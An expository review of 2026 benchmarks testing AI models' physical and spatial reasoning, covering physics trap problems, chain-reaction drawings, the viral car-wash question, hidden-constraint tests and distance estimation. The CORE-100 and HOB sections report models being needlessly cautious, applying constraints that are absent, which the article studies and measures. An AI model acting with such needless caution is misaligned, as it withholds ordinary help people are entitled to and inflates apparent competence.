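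The researchers worked out in advance what wrong answer the usual method would give, so they could tell when a model had used that method and when it had failed for some other reason. They also measured how often each model failed a trap after solving the original problem, which excludes cases where it could not do the physics. This failure rate was 36% for Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, and 3% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning turned on. Reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, cut the rate for DeepSeek-V4-flash from 21% to 6%.

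The hardest traps were questions in which an approximation no longer holds. Models solved 42% of these, compared with 87% of the traps about incorrect averaging. In one approximation trap, two balls are launched at each other on a frictionless surface. The Earth's rotation curves their paths slightly, and the question was how fast they could go and still just miss. The balls were so large that they would touch before reaching the midpoint, which the usual method does not account for. Models gave the usual method's answer in 18 of 27 attempts.

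Ran and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models remain weak when a condition rules out a familiar method. Their results support this more for a few particular traps than for traps in general, since GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 96.0% of the traps and 98.0% of the original problems. However, the test may overstate that model's ability, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. The advice to walk to a car wash may be a similar error, though it involves a hidden constraint instead of an altered detail.

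### Pictures and video

The traps include every relevant fact in words, whereas people in daily life have to notice the facts themselves. Two tests from November 2026 come closer to daily life.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 vision-language models on drawings of chain reactions. In each drawing, a person pushes a ball, which sets off a series of ramps, seesaws, pendulums or dominoes, and the model has to say which people in the scene will die. A physics simulator supplies the correct answer. The 854 drawings form 427 minimal pairs, in which one small change determines whether one person dies. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw that has spikes above a person's head. The spikes come down if the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, but not if it is 1.5.

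The table gives results for all 854 drawings. The middle columns show how often each model was right about the person whose fate changes between the two drawings of a pair, first without help and then with the deciding calculation written out. A model that gives the same answer for both drawings is right about that person half the time, so 50% shows no skill. The last column shows how often each model, without help, got everyone's fate right in both drawings.

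| Model | No help | With the calculation | Both drawings right, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 51% | 76% | 1% |

Ferrara also tried smaller hints on a subset of 124 drawings. Pointing out the deciding step raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 58% to 73%, but Claude Opus 5.5's only from 59% to 65%. Replacing the drawing with exact coordinates in text raised the scores of the three Claude models tested by at most six points, so trouble seeing the drawing explains little of the failure.

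Ferrara concludes that the strongest models can apply the number that determines the outcome when given it, but fail to work it out on their own. This fits the results, but the written-out calculation provides both a method and numbers, including speeds that a still drawing cannot show. The results therefore do not show whether a model lacked the method or the numbers.

Ferrara also did not measure how well people do. Someone glancing at the seesaw might not distinguish a counterweight of 1.25 squares from one of 1.5, let alone predict what each would do. DominoBench therefore shows a limit on what models can predict without establishing that people would do better.

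*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 410 questions about 200 videos of real events, such as bicycle repairs and rolling marbles. To calculate the kinetic energy of a mechanic's moving hand, for example, a model has to estimate the hand's speed from the video and find a reasonable mass for a hand. The models could search the web and run programs. With partial credit, Gemini-3.6-Flash scored highest at 50.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44.4%. InteractiveOmni-4B scored lowest at 32.6%. The published comparison includes no human score.

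The researchers examined where three models' solutions went wrong. Depending on the model and the type of question, 56% to 92% of solutions had serious problems identifying the necessary quantities or where to get them, while only 6% to 34% had serious problems choosing the formula. Another language model made these ratings, though a second one largely agreed with them.

The low scores may partly reflect problems with the reference answers. Language models helped to write and check them, and some of the answers depend on assumptions such as the mass of a hand, so a model that made a different but reasonable assumption could lose marks. The test also provides little information about effort, because the kinetic energy of a hand does not measure how hard the mechanic is working.

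### From textbook problems to everyday judgment

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of Ran and colleagues' 436 textbook problems but scored 44.4% on the video questions. The two tests differ in subject and scoring, so the results are only roughly comparable. A textbook problem includes the relevant objects and their measurements. Someone deciding whether a shelf will hold a box of books has to work these out, but usually needs only a rough answer.

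Skill at textbook physics seems to carry over to the part of an everyday problem that resembles a textbook problem. On the video questions that required measurements, Sun and colleagues rated GPT-5.5 at 0.93 out of 1 for choosing a formula but only 0.42 for identifying the quantities and their sources. Most of the models in DominoBench improved a great deal once they had the calculation.

Models show signs of progress on the rest. GPT-6.1-Sol got both drawings right in 40% of pairs without help, three times the rate of GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier model from the same company. But neither test measures everyday judgment well, because both require more exact answers than people usually need. Someone moving a sofa only needs to know whether it is too heavy to carry alone, not its weight to the nearest kilogram. None of these tests includes questions about how much effort an action takes, so high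 scores on them would not show that a model can judge physical cost.

### What models now get right and wrong

Models correctly answer most written multiple-choice questions about familiar objects in widely used languages. On the translated questions of *Global PIQA*, Gemma 4 31B averaged 91.0% in languages with plenty of training text, but 75.0% in those with little. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in August 2026, also solved most textbook problems that state all the facts, including most of those with one altered condition.

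Models predict the broad course of a chain reaction better than its close calls. In November 2026, four Claude models were right 85% to 90% of the time about people in Ferrara's drawings whose fate did not depend on the small change. But they gave identical answers to both drawings in at least half of the pairs. On the 124-drawing subset, Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model tested without help, got both drawings right in 24% of pairs. For pendulums, even with the calculation written out, the four models correctly predicted the deciding person's fate only 61% to 68% of the time. Their errors often came from mistakes in multi-stage calculations.

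## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

Benchmarks of household physics seldom test whether a model knows how much effort an action takes. A question that spread across social media in February 2026 comes closer. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The walk is short and easy, but it would leave the car behind. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a Mastodon user who put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking.

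The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This is a presence constraint, meaning a hidden requirement that an object be at the destination.

### The test on 53 models

Within days, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test. It was run through Opper, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose driving. Wunderlich then asked each model ten times, and only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

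Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some mentioned the car and still recommended walking. In the raw answers Opper published, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking "will allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, but then chose walking.

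Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro correctly chose driving on the first run, but their reasoning was no better than that of the models that chose walking. Both argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Over the next ten runs, Sonar repeated this argument but recommended walking every time.

Wunderlich also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the models scored higher. The comparison is loose because each person answered only once, so the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly, while GPT-5's 70% is the share of one model's answers that were correct. People taking a quick survey may also answer without reading carefully. In a later study, trained raters judged 100 questions with hidden constraints and chose the action that met the constraint about 96%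 of the time.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay offered an early explanation, suggesting that the failures came mostly from small models or from models with their "thinking" mode turned off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version never was. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was always right.

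### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blamed the question instead of the models. IBM quotes one person who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't say where the car is, and someone whose car was already at the car wash could sensibly walk there.

*The Car Wash Test*, an essay on the viral question, answers this with Grice's maxims of conversation. If a speaker mentions nothing unusual, listeners assume the speaker is with the car, the car runs, and the trip is to get it washed. The question also offers driving as an option, which would be odd if the car were already there.

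Jo tested the objection more directly, with the distance changed to 100 metres. Given the question with no other instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 attempts. When Jo added a profile stating that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in six of 20 attempts. The missing detail may therefore explain some of the failures, but most remained after Jo supplied it.

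A model could also ask where the car is. Hay thought this would "get annoying really quickly" if models did it for every request, which seems right for a question most people can answer without clarification.

### How distance affects the answer

Counting right answers doesn't show how strongly a model favoured walking, or why. Li and colleagues therefore measured the strength of the preference in seven models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:", and read off the probabilities that the next word would be "walk" or "drive". They combined the two into a score:

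s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

Each model's score is the log-odds of walking, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and −2.4 means "drive" is about eleven times as likely as "walk". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and the highest is equivalent to odds of about a million to one in favour of walking.

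The team then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for a short trip and driving for a long one. A model that understood that the car had to be at the car wash would favour driving at every distance, so its score would stay below zero.

None of the models produced that flat line. The preference for walking to the car wash fell smoothly as the distance grew, just as it did for the coffee shop. The need for the car only moved the whole curve down by a roughly constant amount, δ:

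s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models, and the two curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97. Qwen3-32B, a typical case, scored +8.4 for coffee 10 metres away, or about 4,400 to one in favour of walking, and +4.9 for a car wash at the same distance, or about 130 to one. The need for the car greatly reduced the odds, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It first preferred driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

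These models respond to distance as a cost, since they favour walking less as the trip gets longer. Their mistake is in how they combine that cost with feasibility. SayCan, the kitchen robot, multiplied an action's usefulness by its chance of success, so an impossible action scored zero however useful it was. The seven models applied only a finite penalty for leaving the car behind, and in six of them the convenience of walking outweighed that penalty at short distances.

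Some of the models also misjudged how far is too far to walk. GPT-OSS-120B switched to driving for coffee at 500 metres and Qwen3-4B at 10 kilometres, while GPT-OSS-20B still preferred walking at 100 kilometres. These scores measure a model's preference before it has written any reasoning, so its advice after reasoning might be better. They also can't show whether the model represents anything like effort or has only learned to associate short distances with the word "walk".

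GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to prefer driving in all six wordings of the car wash question. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to one, so a small shift was enough to put driving ahead. Li and colleagues conclude that it was right because it leans toward driving in general. A preference for walking that weakens with distance doesn't by itself show that a model has missed the need to bring the car, since a model that allowed for some chance that the person didn't need it would also favour walking less over long distances. But in Wunderlich's test the same model chose walking nine times out of ten, so its correct answers to the six wordings did not reflect a firm grasp that the car has to be at the car wash.

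The pattern was similar for filling up at a petrol station 50 metres away and for replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, the six failing models got nine of 108 prompts right.

The models did better when the obstacle was weight. Li and colleagues asked six of the seven models about getting a large purchase home over distances from 50 metres to 50 kilometres. Four chose the option suited to the size of the load at every distance. In another test, the models could save time by moving an object weighing 180 to 270 kilograms alone. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B never chose to, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B always did, even to save only a minute.

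### Other hidden constraints

To see how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, a set of 500 prompts. Each scenario has a tempting cue, such as a place that is near, quick or cheap. In the basic version, a hidden constraint rules out the tempting choice. Apart from presence constraints, the benchmark covers four kinds:

- Capability: the means cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa home on foot.
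- Validity: a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tyre.
- Scope: the place does not offer the service, such as tyre repair at an ordinary petrol station.
- Procedure: the person has missed a step or a time window, such as a shop's opening hours.

Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and another model graded the answers. When a constraint applied, they were right 84.2% of the time on average. Presence constraints, which require an object to be at the destination, were the hardest, at 61.5%, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 got 99.4% right when the means could not do the job but only 60.6% on presence constraints, so its difficulty with physical limits depends on the kind of constraint.

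The cue may account for part of this difference. HOB pairs presence constraints only with cues about nearness or speed, and nearness was the most misleading cue. Accuracy also varied with the cue's strength, rising from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one in 19 scenarios that came in three versions. The strong version of the car wash scenario puts the car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door, and the weak version puts it about two miles away. This fits the distance experiment, in which models favored walking more strongly at shorter distances.

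HOB also includes versions without the constraint, such as a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, which suggests that some of their correct answers to the original questions came from a tendency to choose the cautious option. But the rewritten questions were a poor control because they differed from the originals in length by ten words on average, and because the grading model was given the constraint, which affected the results.

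In a separate check, GPT-5.4 was given a description of the constraint in one version of a question, then graded answers to the version without it. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. A grader told about a constraint that isn't in the question can make models look more cautious than they are.

### Scoring questions in pairs

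CORE-100 is the team's more careful test, with 100 scenarios built as minimal pairs. The hidden constraint applies in the "Active" version (the couch) but not in the "Removed" version (the lamp). The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and the team kept a scenario only if at least four raters agreed on the better action and the small edit reversed their choice. The team fixed the set before showing it to any model, then tested ten models in July 2026, asking each to choose between two options seven times per version.

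CORE-100 does not include the car wash scenario, so its results don't depend on the viral question. The scenario was one of 15 that failed the human checks even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues don't report which version of it failed, so its exclusion doesn't show that people found the original question ambiguous.

The main measure is selectivity:

S = p(Active) − p(Removed)

Both terms are the probability of choosing the cautious action, which would satisfy the constraint. A model that recommends driving to have the car washed and walking to buy the gift card scores 1. A model that always recommends driving, or always recommends walking, scores 0.

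Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action on every Active question and on 18% of Removed ones, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, but that figure is biased upward because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

The table shows these results alongside those of three other models. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios with a presence constraint. Selectivity is calculated from unrounded figures.

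| | Cautious choice, Active | Cautious choice, Removed | Selectivity | Cautious choice, Active, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

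Ordinary tests of hidden constraints ask only Active questions, so their accuracy is just p(Active). A model that always chose caution would score 100% on such a test without noticing a single constraint. A fairer score averages the accuracy on the two versions:

paired accuracy = [p(Active) + 1 − p(Removed)] / 2

A model that always chose caution would get a paired score of 50%. Opus 4.6 drops from 100% on the ordinary score to 91% on the paired score, which moves it from first place to fourth, and GPT-5.4 drops from 92% to about 80%. The ordinary score exceeds the paired score by half the difference between the rate of needless caution and the rate of missed constraints. All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a constraint, so their ordinary scores were all too high.

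A model that is needlessly cautious also fails to weigh physical effort. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes little, but the same caution could lead a model to recommend hiring help to move a lamp.

Presence constraints were the exception. When one applied, the ten models chose the cautious action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. They chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. All of GPT-5.4's misses, to within rounding, were in scenarios with presence constraints.

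When a clause stated the constraint explicitly, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, every model was right at least 95% of the time. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. This helps explain why mentioning Jo's parked Honda in the profile had so little effect, since the model still had to infer the constraint from that fact.

### Salience bias

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of the problem that they call salience bias. Prominent but irrelevant details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating and overlook a condition the task depends on. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 impossible requests, averaging six distracting numbers each.

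In one request, a user asks how many trips it will take to move 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres by hand, and what the trips will cost. The worker carries the sand in a funnel with an open outlet, takes 60 steps a minute, and can move up to 8 kilograms per load. Each trip costs 8 yuan. A model that answers "38 trips" has done the arithmetic correctly, but the plan would fail because the sand would drain through the funnel's outlet.

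A model passed only if it identified the problem promptly and declined to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, passing 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 passed less than 30% of the time. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until strong models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed them. They also failed any model that noticed the problem halfway through its calculation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. Choosing between two options is evidently much easier than stopping to say that a detailed request makes no sense.

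The study also claims that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. The researchers took cases in which four models had identified the problem but continued anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the impossible step was possible. The models then answered correctly in 90% to 97% of those cases.

This is good evidence that noticing a problem does not always change a model's advice. It is weaker evidence about what models know, because the researchers chose cases in which the models had already shown that they knew about the problem. They did not retest the cases in which a model never mentioned it, which made up 31.1% of Opus 4.7's responses and 59.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. Other results also suggest that models can have the relevant knowledge without using it. Stating the constraint had a large effect in CORE-100, and *LLMs Know the Constraint But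 Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that two models' internal activations register whether a constraint applies.

### Can better prompts fix it?

If models know about the constraint but don't use it, the right instructions might help. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before giving advice. This raised its score on the car wash question from 0 to 17 out of 20, far more than the user profile had. Stating the task seems to have been the step that mattered. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

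The remedy worked less well inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the same four steps on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. But when the steps were placed in the long instructions for a job-interview coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Those instructions included "Lead with specifics", and Jo argues that they pushed the model to answer before it reasoned. One response began with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the car had to be driven there. Jo's argument is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, and Jo did not test them separately.

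Wu and colleagues also found large gains when they tested three warnings on two models, with pass rates rising by 18 to 31 percentage points. One warning told the model to check first that the tools and conditions made the task possible. However, every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The study didn't test whether the warnings also made models reject feasible requests.

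Paired scoring can reveal whether a prompt just makes a model more cautious about everything, because p(Active) and p(Removed) would then rise together and selectivity would stay the same. Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to test three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the conditions for achieving the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement. DeepSeek R1's selectivity rose by 0.04 when it was asked to break the goal into steps.

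Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. It chose the cautious action 0.4 percentage points more often when the constraint applied and 4.9 points more often when it didn't, so the prompt did almost nothing for the presence constraints this model was missing. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model started answering as if the constraint always applied. An ordinary test would have missed this, since the model's accuracy on Active questions hardly changed.

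On HOB, the same instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. GPT-5.4 also improved on HOB's constraint-free questions, so needless caution can't fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks. The format may be part of the reason, because HOB let models answer freely, while CORE-100 told them to put their choice on the first line. On CORE-100, a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand would choose before listing any conditions, which is the order that Jo suspected of causing the problem. The CORE-100 results are a good reason to doubt gains measured on Active questions alone, but they don't rule out that reasoning before answering helps.

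### How newer models do

Current models may well pass the original question. In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, a later poll, all six models chose to take the car, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But each model voted only once, and the question asked whether to "take my car" instead of whether to drive, which draws attention to the car. Sonar Pro also cited the viral test in its answer. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky had already said that the question was no longer useful because models had learned it.

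A model can answer the original question correctly and still fail similar ones. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in the poll but missed more than half of the presence constraints on CORE-100. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none, so by July 2026 some models had largely overcome this failure, at least when choosing between two options. They still applied constraints that weren't there in 17% to 18% of the Removed questions, compared with 10% for people.

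The newest models with published results on hidden constraints are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Those results come from SaliTrap, which has no paired questions. No one appears to have published HOB, CORE-100 or SaliTrap scores for the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

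## How well do models judge distance and layout?

The car wash question states how far away the car wash is. In daily life, people usually have to judge distance from what they can see or remember, and work out which way to go. Current models are good at telling which of two things is nearer. They are less accurate at estimating distances in metres, but so are people. Models also make mistakes when they lose track of a route or confuse one viewpoint with another.

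### Ordering, measuring and mapping

Ranking distances takes the least information. Someone can see that a chair is nearer than a door without knowing how far away either is. Estimating a distance in meters also requires a sense of scale. Combining routes into a map is harder still because all the distances and turns have to fit together. But a map lets people take shortcuts they have never tried. The psychologists Siegel and White proposed in 1975 that people learn a new area in stages, first landmarks, then the routes between them, and finally the overall layout.

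Suppose a walker leaves home and goes 500 metres north, turns right and goes 400 metres, then turns right again and goes 200 metres. The first turn points the walker east and the second points them south, so the last leg cancels 200 of the 500 metres north. The walker ends up 400 metres east and 300 metres north of home. By Pythagoras, the straight-line distance home is

√(400² + 300²) = 500 metres

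although the walker has covered 1,100. The walker is facing south, so the direct way home is about 53 degrees to the right.

Some mistakes change only the distance in this answer, while others also change the direction. A walker who underestimates every leg by 10% will think home is 450 metres away but will still set off in the right direction. A walker who remembers the second turn as a left will think home is about 806 metres away and head the wrong way.

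### Places and routes in text

Researchers can test reasoning like the walker's using only text. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) describes an early test called MANGO, based on the mazes in text adventure games such as *Zork I*. A model read a record of someone's moves through a maze and answered questions such as how to get from one room to another. The questions are easy for people, but GPT-4, the best language model at the time, did poorly.

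*MapEval* (2025) included 47 questions about real places, such as what the straight-line distance is between the Atomium in Brussels and the Belfry of Bruges. The best model got 51% right without external tools, and the best score with them was 85%.

A wrong answer about Brussels and Bruges could mean that the model didn't know where the landmarks are or that it miscalculated. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested knowledge of locations and calculation separately in 14 models, using text alone. Given the latitude and longitude of two places, GPT-5.1 calculated the distance between them with an average error of 0.1%. This calculation is harder than the walker's because it has to allow for the curve of the Earth. But when the models had to name the city at a given pair of coordinates, they were right only 1% to 23% of the time, though this scoring is somewhat harsh because a model got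 no credit for naming a neighbouring city. They named the right country 59% to 97% of the time.

Coarse knowledge can lead models to make confident mistakes about direction. Portland, Oregon, is farther north than Toronto, but models tended to place Toronto farther north, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. When Truong and colleagues added the coordinates to the question, the models corrected this kind of error. But the test had only 22 questions, and the models scored 0% on two other kinds of question even with coordinates.

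Models are even less accurate about individual streets. In *LimoBench*, Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. Typical questions were how far apart two named places are by bike, or which five supermarkets are nearest to a school. Without map tools, average scores for models from several companies ranged from 0.5% to 12.0%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. With a map database and a route planner, they ranged from 92.2% to 100%.

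The test is stricter than everyday life requires. A route distance counted as correct only if it was within 1%, or 16 metres on a 1.6-kilometre ride, which few residents could manage from memory. But in a preliminary check in four cities, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash often misplaced locations by hundreds of metres, and sometimes by several kilometres. In West Lafayette, GPT-6 Luna chose the right one of eight compass directions 20% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With more reasoning, GPT-6 Luna's overall score rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. A model without a map is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular pharmacy is close enough to walk to.

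A model can have information about where places are and still not use it to plan a short route. In *ItinBench* (2026), telling models to make a travel itinerary efficient generally did not shorten the route. The excess distance fell from about 25% to 15% when the prompt also stated in words which places were close together. A newer reasoning model had an excess of about 7% to 9% when told to optimise the route.

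Training on text-like data can also produce a more map-like representation. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small models on written records of movement through grids. The model trained on random wandering developed such a representation, but those trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on the directions in the prompt.

### Which is nearer, and by how much?

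Pictures supply information that these text questions leave out, but the model has to extract the distances from them. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (Li and Yu, 2026) tests this with CRISP, a set of 9,839 questions about 1,162 photographs of rooms and streets. Numbered dots mark the objects, so the model doesn't have to find them by name. Some questions ask which of two objects is nearer, and others ask for a distance in metres.

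Qwen3-VL-32B chose the nearer object 87.8% of the time but scored only 47.7% for distances in metres. The two figures use different scales. Guessing between two objects gives 50%, while the distance score is the share of ten tolerances that an answer meets, from an error of less than 50% down to less than 5%. A model that was always wrong by 25%, such as answering 3 metres when the true distance was 4, would meet the five widest tolerances and score 50%, close to Qwen3-VL-32B's score. Estimates with that much error are imprecise but often good enough for deciding whether to get up and fetch something.

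The comparison questions were also fairly easy, because Li and Yu required the two distances to differ by at least a metre. The metric questions were harder than they might appear, because a single photograph does not fix the scale of a scene. A small room seen from close up can look like a large one seen from farther away. Li and Yu withheld the camera details that would help determine the scale, so the models had to rely on the usual sizes of familiar objects. The published comparison doesn't include human results.

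*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include human scores. Its benchmark, ActSpace-Bench, has 994 questions about 72 real indoor scenes. A model starts with one photograph and can take up to 40 steps, such as moving forward or turning left, to see more of the scene. After each step, it receives a new photograph and a written record of how far it has moved and turned.

The table shows scores for the two models that did best when exploring on their own. The human experts, who answered 196 of the questions, did not explore but saw the photographs that contained the necessary evidence, which gave them an advantage over the models. The scores for distance in metres use the same tolerance scale as CRISP.

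| | Guessing | People, given the evidence | Claude Opus 5.5, exploring | GPT-6.1 Sol, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing distances | 37% | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Distance in metres | 17% | 65% | 54% | 53% |
| Direction from an object's position | 25% | 89% | 72% | 71% |
| Direction from the starting view | 22% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| All questions | 26% | 83% | 74% | 69% |

Human experts scored 33 points lower on estimating distances in metres than on comparing distances, about the same drop as Claude Opus 5.5. The drop is therefore hard to treat as a weakness specific to systems without bodies, at least when distances are judged from photographs.

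GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1% on those 196 questions when shown the same essential photographs as the experts, who scored 82.5%. When Liu, Li and colleagues instead gave it every view along the shortest route through the evidence, in order and with the camera's movements, it scored 89.7% on the full set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.6% on the same route. GPT-6.1 Sol's lower score when exploring therefore comes largely from failing to find or remember the evidence.

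### Do models underestimate distance?

In ActSpace-Bench, 20 of the 23 models typically underestimated distances, with a median ratio of estimated to true distance below 1. The strongest models were more precise with the ideal route. The share of answers within 25% of the true distance rose from about 70% to 84% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But their median ratios stayed near 0.95, so they would typically estimate a distance of 4 metres as 3.8 metres.

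Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the models' sense of scale, since it remained when the models had all the necessary views. This is plausible, but the benchmark's definition of distance may also contribute. The correct answers are distances between the objects' centres, so a model that estimated the gap between the nearest edges of a sofa and a table would give a smaller number even if its sense of scale were perfect.

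A consistent bias would also leave comparisons intact. If a model underestimates every distance by 5%, it still ranks the nearest object as nearest. This fits the finding that when the commercial models gave two distances and also said which was longer, the answers conflicted at most 2.9% of the time.

### Imagining that something has moved

Planning often depends on predicting distances, such as how close a chair will be to the wall after someone moves it. In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture, described how one object moved, and asked about the result. The pictures showed either simulated rooms or real tabletops filmed during robot experiments.

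At their lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 30 points lower on the simulated scenes:

| | Simulated rooms | Real tabletops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 54.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 56.6% | 85.3% |
| People | 64.2% | 77.2% |
| Guessing | 35.8% | 37.6% |

The drop came mostly from questions that depend on distances between objects. When asked which three objects would be closest to the moved one, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.4% for real tabletops and 23.3% for simulated rooms. It stayed above 90% on questions about left and right in both settings. Showing the models a picture taken after the movement didn't help with the simulated rooms, so the main difficulty was reading distances from the picture rather than imagining the change.

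People had similar trouble. Their score for the three closest objects fell from 87.2% to 25.0%, and their overall score was 13 points lower on the simulated scenes. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% on those scenes, which is within the margin of error of the human score. The human score is based on only 120 answers, and each model answered only a sample of the questions.

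The difference in scores between the two settings also has several possible explanations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the finer distances and smaller movements in the simulated rooms. But the robot videos are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The questions about real tabletops also state the width of a visible object, which gives the models a scale and could help considerably with the kinds of questions on which scores fell sharply in simulation.

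On real tabletops, both models beat people. They did particularly well on questions that depended on a threshold in centimetres, such as whether the moved object would end up within a given distance of another. GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% of these right at low effort, compared with 71.3% for people. Two people said that judging centimetres from a picture felt unnatural. People also tended to answer as if nothing had moved. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer.

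Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, on about 420,000 questions about simulated rooms. Its score rose from 46.9% to 76.3% on new simulated scenes, and from 42.7% to 59.6% on real tabletops that looked quite different. The model learned from pictures and correct answers, without moving anything. At least some of its earlier difficulty therefore came from a lack of suitable training, which did not require a body.

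### A kilometre on foot

A few photographs can show a whole room or tabletop, but to follow a walk through a city, the viewer has to combine what they saw at different times. *KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 five-option questions about 235 videos of city walks. Each question covers up to ten minutes of video, or about a kilometre on foot. One type asks for the straight-line distance between the start and the end. The wrong options differ from the true distance by at least 100 metres, so a rough estimate is often enough.

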